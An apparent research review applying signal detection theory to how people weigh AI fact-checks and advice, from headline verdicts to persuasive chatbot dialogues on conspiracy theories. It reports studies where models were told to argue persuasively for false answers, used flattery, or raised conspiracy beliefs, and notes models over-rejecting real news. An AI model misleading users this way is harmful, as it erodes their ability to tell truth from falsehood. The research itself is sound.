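Most of the 29-point difference must reflect who chose to look, and at which headlines. If looking had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, the forced group would have believed them about 29 points more often than the control group, and the optional group, which looked at roughly half of the answers, about 15 points more often. The estimated differences are about 4 points and 1 point.

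The journal *PNAS* published the paper by DeVerna and colleagues in December 2024 and does not appear to have issued a correction, but some accounts of the paper contain errors. Dolan, for instance, presents the 18-point gain in discernment as a gain in belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points. The paper's title can also mislead readers, because the decrease it mentions happened for particular combinations of headline and verdict, while the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

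### How a verdict moves the threshold

Suppose a user lowers the threshold of evidence he needs to believe a claim when an assistant calls it true, and raises it when the assistant calls it false. His own impression of the claim and his own d′ stay the same.

Take the invented user from earlier, whose own d′ is 0.78. Say that he applies a threshold of c = −0.4 after the verdict "true" and c = 0.6 after the verdict "false". The formulas z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c then give his rates:

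- After "true", z(H) = 0.39 + 0.4 = 0.79 and z(F) = −0.39 + 0.4 = 0.01, so he believes 78.5% of true claims and 50.4% of false ones.
- After "false", z(H) = 0.39 − 0.6 = −0.21 and z(F) = −0.39 − 0.6 = −0.99, so he believes 41.7% of true claims and 16.1% of false ones.

These are almost exactly the rates that the credulous and skeptical assistants produced in the first example. Now the same man switches between them from one claim to the next. How often he is in each state depends on the assistant. If it labels a share *a* of true claims "true", and a share *b* of false claims "true", his overall rates are:

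H = 0.785*a* + 0.417(1 − *a*)

F = 0.504*b* + 0.161(1 − *b*)

The shares *a* and *b* are the assistant's own hit rate and false-alarm rate. With an assistant at *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.10, the user believes 73% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a d′ of about 1.5. The table compares this assistant with others, including GPT-3.5 when it had to choose a verdict.

| Assistant | *a* | *b* | True claims he believes | False claims he believes | d′ | c |
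|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Accurate | 85% | 10% | 73% | 20% | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| "False" for 90% of all claims | 10% | 10% | 45% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5, made to choose | 35% | 10% | 55% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 79% | 16% | 1.78 | 0.10 |

The assistant that labels 90% of all claims "false" gives no information about which ones are false. It makes the user more skeptical. It also makes him slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, because its labels change his threshold for believing a claim but are unrelated to whether the claim is true. For the same reason, an assistant that is equally accurate on true and false claims has to be right about 55% of the time before it helps this user.

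If the assistant is never wrong, the user's assisted d′ is his own d′ plus the distance between his two thresholds, or 0.78 + 1.0 = 1.78. This distance measures how much weight he gives to the verdicts, and it limits how much any assistant can help or harm him. An assistant that was always wrong would lower his d′ to 0.78 − 1.0 = −0.22, and he would believe false claims slightly more often than true ones.

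The human fact-checks in the experiment were never wrong, so the same formula applies to them. Their readers' d′ was about 0.6 higher than the control group's, which means that the thresholds after "true" and after "false" were about 0.6 apart. The belief rates show that nearly all of this gap came from a lower threshold after "true".

The calculation for the invented user assumes that, among true claims and among false claims separately, the assistant's errors are unrelated to how convincing the user finds each claim. This matters because a verdict changes his answer only when his impression of the claim lies between his two thresholds. He believes claims above the upper threshold and rejects claims below the lower one, whatever the verdict. His d′ would be only about 1.0 if all of the accurate assistant's errors fell on these borderline claims, and 1.8 if none did. A d′ near 1.0 is a real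 possibility when the news is very recent, since both the user and the assistant may have little information.

The calculation also assumes that right and wrong verdicts move the threshold equally. The experiment does not fit this well, because only the wrong "false" verdicts lowered belief. Users would benefit from the opposite pattern, but this result rests on only four wrong verdicts. A re-analysis of ten advice datasets gives a better idea of what is typical.

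### How accurate newer assistants are on true and on false claims

If verdicts work roughly this way, an assistant's accuracy on true claims matters as much as its accuracy on false ones. Many tests don't report the two separately.

One of the larger tests is by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on its six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The main comparison used more than 6,000 claims. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six ratings equally.

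Without outside information, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning did little better. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source. When given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best standard model reached 0.90, but each summary included PolitiFact's rating.

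These models date from early 2025 or before, and choosing among six ratings is harder than telling true from false. The macro F1 scores also don't show whether the models rated claims too harshly or too leniently. Fact-checkers' archives are not ideal for measuring this, because they contain so few true claims. According to *Fact-check?*, only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". On such a collection, a program could be right most of the time by always answering "false".

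Some models avoid giving a verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1, working without outside sources, answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims. Users might then fall back on their own judgment, but the results for "unsure" verdicts in the headline experiment suggest that they might also take the answer as mild support for the claim.

*Fact-check?*, the paper on Grok, has better evidence about both kinds of claim. It covers posts on X that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Grok gave a definite verdict on 19,042 of them, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". GPT-3.5 gave only three "true" verdicts out of 40, but it judged different material, and nobody knows exactly how many of the X posts were true.

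As a check, the researchers had Perplexity judge a sample of the posts. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If we take Perplexity's verdicts as correct, Grok labelled about 82% of the true posts and 17% of the false posts "true". That gives Grok a d′ of about 1.8 and almost no bias toward either verdict. An assistant like that would raise the invented user's d′ from 0.78 to 1.34.

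This estimate is probably optimistic. Perplexity makes mistakes too, and if the two assistants share some of them, Grok will look more accurate than it is. Professional fact-checkers agreed with Grok much less often than Perplexity did, but almost as often as they agreed with one another. The estimate also leaves out the posts on which Grok's verdict was mixed, about a fifth of those it answered. Perplexity judged 100 of the 167 mixed cases it could resolve to be accurate, so here too, posts with unclear verdicts were more often true than false. Grok's users also have little to help them spot its errors, since only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most referred vaguely to reports or searches.

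Some recent models still reject too much news of particular kinds. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models the text of news articles, without web access, and asked them to judge whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled real entertainment stories "fake" 8.8 percentage points more often than real hard news, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the gap was 10.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. (Lai calls these errors false positives, because "fake" is the positive answer in that study. With "true" as the positive answer, they are misses.)

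Writing style explains little of this, since rewriting the entertainment stories to read like hard news had only small and inconsistent effects. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Telling DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news roughly halved its errors on real stories, and it still caught about as many fakes. It seems to have become better at telling real stories from fake ones, because if it had only become more likely to call stories real, it would have missed more fakes. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

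*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured sensitivity and threshold directly in three small open models that answered trivia questions. Sensitivity here meant how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-7B had higher sensitivity than Llama-3-8B and a lower threshold, but Llama did better on a standard score for how well confidence matches accuracy. Much of Mistral's lead in sensitivity disappears when the answers are grouped differently, so the ranking is uncertain. The study also concerns models' confidence in their own answers, which is a different task from judging other people's claims.

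Some tests of assistants contain only falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports one that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The questions were based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these narratives and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging about chatbots' resistance to propaganda, but it doesn't show whether they can tell true from false, because a chatbot that answered "false" to every question would have had a perfect score.

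## Do users follow right advice more than wrong advice?

The calculations for the invented user assumed that right and wrong verdicts sway him equally. If he could tell the assistant's mistakes from its correct answers, he would gain much more from it, and even an unreliable assistant would do him little harm. Advice discrimination measures this ability: how much more readily a person follows an assistant when it is right than when it is wrong.

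Two kinds of experiment have produced results that seem to conflict. When an AI system gives a short verdict, people mostly keep their own answer, but they accept right verdicts somewhat more often than wrong ones. When a chatbot argues for an answer in conversation, people often give in, and those who were unsure at first accept false answers about as readily as true ones.

### Treating advice as the signal

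Signal detection theory can measure advice discrimination if we treat right advice like true claims and wrong advice like false ones. Following right advice is then a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The idea comes from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which applied it to people whose job is to notice inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

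The comparison includes only cases where the user and the assistant disagree, because a user who already agrees has nothing to decide. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The hit rate H is how often the user switches to the assistant's answer when the assistant is right. The false-alarm rate F is how often the user switches when the assistant is wrong.

The formulas for d′ and c stay the same, but they now describe how a user responds to the assistant's advice. A d′ of zero means that he follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means that he is reluctant to follow advice, and a negative c means that he is eager to. An eager follower may still disbelieve many claims, because the assistant may tell him they are false. He may also judge claims very well with an advice d′ of zero, as long as the assistant is usually right.

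### Short verdicts: people mostly keep their own answer

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, and endoscopists growths in colonoscopy videos. Other participants had looked for deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or predicted which offenders the police would rearrest. Only the tenth dataset, from the experiment with ChatGPT's verdicts on forty political headlines, used advice from a chatbot. In most of the others, a specialised program gave a label or a probability.

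Across the datasets the AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so they followed wrong advice 20% of the time. These pooled rates give:

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

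c = −[z(0.34) + z(0.20)] / 2 = 0.63

So people had a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a strong reluctance to follow either.

The two rates are rougher than the number of judgments suggests. In four of the datasets, different people judged the cases with and without advice, so nobody could observe a change of mind. Berger and colleagues inferred how often people changed their minds from the difference between the groups' averages, and counted it as zero whenever the average with advice was further from the AI's answer. The endoscopists judged the same videos twice, but at least two weeks apart, and they would probably have changed some diagnoses even without advice.

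Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how accurate a person will be with advice. If p is the person's accuracy alone and q is the AI's, then:

Accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The three terms cover the ways of ending up right. Both may be right from the start, the person may be right and reject wrong advice, or the person may be wrong and accept right advice. The formula assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Rearranged, it shows the gain over the person's unaided accuracy:

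Gain = (1 − p)q × H − p(1 − q) × F

In the pooled data, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse in 13%. People accepted the AI's correction in 34% of the first group and abandoned their right answer in 20% of the second, which implies a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in accuracy (0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20). Berger and colleagues' separate estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a gain nearer to 3 points. If people had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have gained 8 points, even though their advice discrimination would have been zero.

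How well people need to tell right advice from wrong depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. They gain from advice when H/F is greater than their own odds of being right divided by the AI's odds. In the hotel review study, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained even if they had followed wrong advice six times as readily as right advice. With the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they had to follow right advice at least 1.4 times as readily as wrong advice. In the headline experiment, people alone were right about 70% of the time and ChatGPT only about half the time, so they would have needed a ratio of more than 2.

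### What the reader of the advice adds

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, though it required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

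The second person, who had not seen the advice, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Treating these rates as responses to advice gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. These people separated right from wrong advice about as well as people who had read it and could weigh it against their own view. Users' modest ability to tell right advice from wrong in these datasets may therefore come only from ordinary knowledge of the subject, not from any skill at spotting an AI's mistakes.

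Berger and colleagues say advice did worse than the procedure because people discriminate too poorly between right and wrong advice and follow too little advice overall. Judging by the pooled rates, following too little advice explains almost the whole difference, because d′ is nearly the same in both cases while c differs by almost a full standard deviation. Better discrimination would still help a great deal, but the second person didn't provide it.

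In 16 conditions across four of the datasets, people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, such as highlighted words, heatmaps or similar examples. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of explanations making people better at telling right advice from wrong, or more willing to follow advice. More skilled and less skilled participants also did not differ systematically in how they used advice.

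### Conversations with advisors that are always, sometimes or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which the advice came as an argument. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

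The advisor was usually a language model told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed to say false things. It built up a track record over the first four conversations. A helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half of the time. In the fifth conversation, all three kinds argued against the participant's own answer.

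In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students received no feedback. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a "hint", a single line stating which answer was correct. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either an AI model or another participant, always with feedback. The models were GPT-4.5 in the early experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The table shows how often participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

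| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback | Fifth piece of advice | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | yes | right half the time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | no | right half the time | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | yes | always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | no | always wrong | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | yes | always wrong | 25% | – | 6% |
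| 3, hint | no | always wrong | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, conversation with AI | yes | right half the time | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, conversation with a person | yes | right half the time | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants followed advisors with a good record much more than those with a bad one (67% versus 21% in the third experiment). Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference. Participants followed the advisor with the bad record slightly more (48% versus 38%), but chance could explain that gap.

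The figures of 67% and 21% are both false-alarm rates, because the advisor always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question. That question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Participants who had learned to trust their advisor were misled about three times as often as those who had learned to distrust it. In signal detection terms, their threshold for following advice was about 1.25 standard deviations lower. Learning whom to trust is useful when past accuracy predicts future accuracy, but it doesn't protect users from an occasional error by an assistant that is usually right.

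Participants still followed advisors they judged to be less reliable. In the second experiment, they correctly reported that the helpful advisor had made fewer errors than the other two, yet they followed all three about equally. Students in the first experiment rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. The instructions had warned them that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically.

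Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. In support of this, participants in the fourth experiment adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first-conversation disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisors. But a good record may also add some trust. Among conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, its success rose from 74% at the start to 90% after a helpful record.

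Outside an experiment, people often don't find out quickly whether an answer was right, so their own knowledge is the main check on the assistant. Even that check may weaken as they use the assistant. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, participants' unassisted accuracy fell over four weeks.

### True and false answers from the same kind of advisor

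In the final conversations of the first experiment, the advisor was right for about half of the participants, which allows a direct estimate of how well they could tell right advice from wrong. The advisor succeeded 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one. That gives a d′ of −0.21 and a c of −0.81, meaning that these participants were very eager to follow the advisor and had no measurable ability to tell when it was right. Their accuracy on those questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

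With only about 120 participants, the margin of error for d′ runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.3. Participants may therefore have been slightly able to tell true answers from false ones, and there is no good evidence that false answers were truly more persuasive.

The choice of questions also exaggerates how readily participants switched answers. Each participant's final question was the one they were least sure of among either their right answers or their wrong ones. Their average confidence was 21%, and someone that unsure may give a different answer when asked again. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − confidence)/2, or about 40%. The advisor's overall success rate of 79% is still far higher, by an amount equivalent to lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation.

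The experiment's most important limit is that it instructed the models to persuade. Ordinary assistants usually try to give the right answer, make mistakes by accident, and may hedge or leave a doubtful point open. The experiment shows how well people resist fluent arguments for an assigned answer, but not how well they notice an assistant's accidental mistakes, which can be just as fluent.

Users followed true advice more often than false advice under some conditions. Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements between users and AI advisors from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the truth of the advice was independent of the advisor's record. The AI persuaded users 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% of the time when it was false (d′ = 0.32, c = −0.72).

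Almost all of this advantage came from participants who were confident. The researchers' statistical model predicts the following success rates for the advisor.

| Participant's initial confidence | Advisor argues for the true answer | Advisor argues for the false answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.04 | −0.93 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.49 | −0.50 |

Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were right. People who were confidently wrong gave in nearly as often as people who were unsure, which is encouraging if we want AI to correct mistaken beliefs. But few initial answers were both confident and right. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't already know.

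Part of the truth advantage arose because the model sometimes conceded when it had to argue for a false answer. It did so in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a true answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the model had to argue that it would reach half its day-ten size on day five. The right answer is day nine, and the model conceded more than half the time. Without the conversations in which the model conceded, the overall truth advantage shrinks to the edge of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remains.

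Human advisors in the fourth experiment succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a d′ of 0.83. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a d′ of 0.44. The experiment was too small to show that the difference in d′ is real. Most of the human advantage arose when people had to argue against their own answer. They were bad at defending what they thought was false, and GPT-5, which never conceded, seems to have had less trouble doing so.

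### Why labels and conversations give opposite thresholds

When people have some knowledge to rely on, they distinguish right advice from wrong about equally well in the two bodies of research. Their d′, which measures this ability, is 0.43 in the ten datasets and 0.49 among participants who were 90% confident in their own answer. But their thresholds differ sharply, at 0.63 in the ten datasets and −0.50 among the 90%-confident participants.

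The form of the advice probably explains much of the gap. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, chance decided whether a student got a conversation or a hint about the same set of questions. Among the students without feedback, the advisor's success in the first four rounds, whenever it disagreed with them, was:

| Type of advice | True answers adopted | False answers adopted | d′ | c |
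|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |

The students with hints were about as reluctant to follow advice as the people in the ten datasets. Conversation made students eager to follow it, but also helped them tell true answers from false ones, perhaps because a false position is harder to defend under questioning. The d′ of 0.93 may partly reflect trust built up over several rounds, since each student here heard either only true or only false advice. In the third experiment, the advantage was hardly visible in the first conversation and grew later.

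A conversation differs from a hint in many ways, and the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. The amount of detail may be one. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 304 participants, varying how much supporting detail an AI's answer contained and how confident it sounded. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position but made fewer of them reverse their own. Wu and colleagues measured movement relative to the AI's position, so their results show how readily people follow the AI, not whether they follow it more when it is right.

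Participants also followed AI advice more when they were unsure. Without feedback, they changed 89% of their answers when unsure and 44% when sure. The kind of question matters as well. A dermatologist looking at a skin lesion can check a program's label against professional knowledge, while few students have a settled opinion on whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Jones and colleagues add that their participants earned nothing for being right and had little emotional stake in the answers. People may resist advice more on political questions, where they often have both knowledge and loyalties.

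Berger and colleagues' formula shows what these differences would mean for a user who is right 70% of the time alone and consults assistants of varying quality.

| How the user treats disagreement | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if assistant is 90% accurate | If 75% accurate | If 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
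| Reluctant, as in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| Eager, as in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues | 76% | 82% | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| Follows all advice | 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Discriminating (invented rates) | 80% | 20% | 90% | 85% | 79% |

The eager user's accuracy depends largely on the assistant's. The reluctant user loses much of the benefit of a good assistant, but a poor one hardly harms him. Only the discriminating user gains a good deal from all three assistants. As assistants become more accurate, eagerness becomes a better policy on average, but the eager user finds the remaining errors harder to avoid.

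### Conversational tone and verification buttons

If arguments in conversation make people eager to follow advice, the assistant's manner may too. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the only tactic in an advisor's opening message that predicted success. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common with participants who were easily persuaded anyway.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly varied an AI assistant's tone. They told 477 participants that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, received false information, and rated how credible it was. In one example, the assistant said ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational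 tone weakens the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

The experiment also tested ways to encourage checking. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Another had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click such a button before continuing, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among participants who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

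The experiment included only false answers, so it doesn't show whether a conversational tone would also make people believe correct answers more, or whether clicking the button would make them doubt correct answers too.

### Warnings, sources and explanations

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice AI "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements. The review distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often mix up. A user may suspect an answer and still rely on it, as the students did with the unhelpful advisor.

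General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment in the review, Kıyak and colleagues found that the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, Spearing and colleagues found that drawing attention to the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements by an AI.

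Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Source citations and visible inconsistencies, however, reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also looks promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. This is consistent with the descriptions making people more skeptical of doubtful answers but not of the rest.

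### Search results that lower belief only in errors

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an aid can make people doubt errors without doubting correct answers. The study used 54 questions on everyday subjects from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each question, language models wrote one correct answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. Each of 560 participants saw nine questions, three with each kind of answer, and rated every answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

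A control group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had a search bar with the question already typed in and had to run the search themselves.

| Condition | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown automatically | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
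| Participants searched themselves | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

When the results appeared automatically, participants rated both kinds of error lower and correct answers the same. When they searched for themselves, they also rated correct answers higher. A general rise in skepticism cannot easily explain either pattern, because it would have lowered the ratings of correct answers too, and these had plenty of room to fall. Nor can a single shift in threshold raise ratings of correct answers while lowering ratings of incorrect ones, as happened in the group that searched.

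Nahar and colleagues could not explain why only the participants' own searches increased belief in correct answers. The search results were equally relevant and accurate in both groups. The researchers suggest that people may be suspicious of evidence an AI system gives for its own answer, but ready to accept evidence it gives against that answer.

The benefit depends on what the search returns. About 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer, and that share would probably be lower for breaking news or an obscure rumour. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which poor search results left people worse at judging claims than if they had not searched. Participants in the third condition also had to search, whereas most users can skip it.

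Search results lowered participants' opinion of the AI model but not their trust in its correct answers. On a five-point scale combining qualities such as competence, reliability and helpfulness, the model's average rating was 3.34 with automatic results and 3.33 when participants searched, compared with 3.55 in the control group.

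## Dialogues that argue against conspiracy theories, and for them

Chatbots easily sway people who are unsure of an answer, but people who believe a conspiracy theory are usually quite sure of it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a chatbot could lower such beliefs by about a fifth in an eight-minute conversation. Many psychologists had thought it nearly impossible to argue people out of them. Two years later, Costello and another group of colleagues found that chatbots could raise undecided people's belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they could lower it.

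### What happened in the conversations

The 2024 experiment went as follows:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, knowing that it was an AI. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory. It had the participant's rating and reasons, and its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" them. In the control group, it chatted about firefighters, American health care, or whether cats are better than dogs.
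4. The participant rated the same sentence again.
5. In the first of the paper's two studies, participants rated it again ten days and two months later.

The researchers analysed only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or more. Belief fell more in the treatment group than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 points in the second. The treatment group in the first study started at about 84 and ended at about 66, so the average participant still leaned towards believing the theory. But 27% of that group had dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not measurably recovered after ten days or two months.

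These figures predate a correction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the analysis code did not apply the screening rules described in the paper, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected data include 2,044 believers with ratings from before and after the conversation, while the original abstract reported 2,190 participants. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

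### Two readings of the result

The conversations do lower belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasts. But each participant discussed only one claim, almost always a false one, so they could have become better at telling true from false or just more skeptical. The model was instructed to argue against whatever theory the participant named, and if that works equally well on true theories, the conversations only make people more skeptical.

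One of two explanations for the fall in belief, the evidence reading, is that people change their minds when someone gives them good reasons. If so, an accurate assistant will help its users tell true from false, and a dishonest one will have more trouble persuading them, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand lean toward this explanation, suggesting that conspiracy believers may simply never have seen strong enough counterevidence.

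On the push reading, people move toward whatever the assistant argues for. The participants ended up nearer the truth because the researchers had the model argue for it, and they would have moved just as far the other way if it had argued against it. Any improvement in telling true from false then comes from the assistant rather than from the participants' own judgment.

Both readings predict that belief will fall when a model argues against a false theory. Their predictions differ when the model argues against a true theory or for a false one.

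### Conspiracies that really happened

A few participants in the second study named conspiracies that had really occurred, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. GPT-4 Turbo rated the plausibility of each theory and put 1.2% of them in its top category, and all of these were real. The model had instructions to argue against these too, but participants' belief in them rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group.

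That number is very weak evidence on its own, because 1.2% of this sample is fewer than 20 people and the margin of error runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The difference between real conspiracies and the rest, about 21 points, was statistically significant. A more persuasive result is that the effect grew as the theories became less plausible. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the least plausible theories, which made up 30% of the total. It fell by 5.5 points for those one step below the most plausible category, a drop that chance could explain.

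This favours the evidence reading, since the same instructions had different effects depending on how good the theory was. But it does not show whether participants resisted bad arguments against MK Ultra or GPT-4 Turbo failed to make any. Language models sometimes concede when they have to defend a falsehood. If that happened here, the assistant, rather than the participants, told the real conspiracies from the imaginary ones.

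### Conspiracies that nobody discussed

Claims that never came up in the conversation are a better test of the user's own judgment. In the first study, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, including that the moon landings were staged and that the British royal family had Princess Diana killed. Average belief in the theories that a participant had not discussed with the model fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

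Belief fell more, by 9.4 points, for theories that participants had believed at the start. The control group's belief in such theories also fell, by 3.3 points, because people who give a high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time.

The researchers had added three real conspiracies to the list, involving MK Ultra, the tobacco industry and Operation Northwoods (a Pentagon proposal to stage attacks and blame Cuba). They used these to calculate a discernment score, which rose by 1.46 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 2.95, so the gain is just short of statistically significant.

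Relative to the control group, belief in the false theories fell by about 4.7 points. If the gap between true and false widened by only about 1.5, belief in the real conspiracies must have fallen by about 3.2. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different statistical models, but it suggests that around two-thirds of the spillover was general skepticism about conspiracies, perhaps with a little improvement in telling true from false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand offer another explanation for the weak result. People may have answered all the items alike because the three true ones were in a block of mostly false ones, which would hide some of the gain.

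*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought it was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI lowered these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, participants who had had this conversation were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new attempt. According to an analysis of the conversations, the AI promoted critical thinking and "epistemic caution". Such caution helps people reject false rumours, but people who had become less willing to believe any claim, true or false, would look equally cautious.

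Other experiments have tested which parts of the conversation change people's beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found that the conversations also work when participants think they are talking to a human. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up by Costello, Pennycook and Rand with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, the effect persisted in most versions. So people seem to respond to what the AI tells them rather than defer to it because it is a machine. This leaves open whether what it tells them has to be true.

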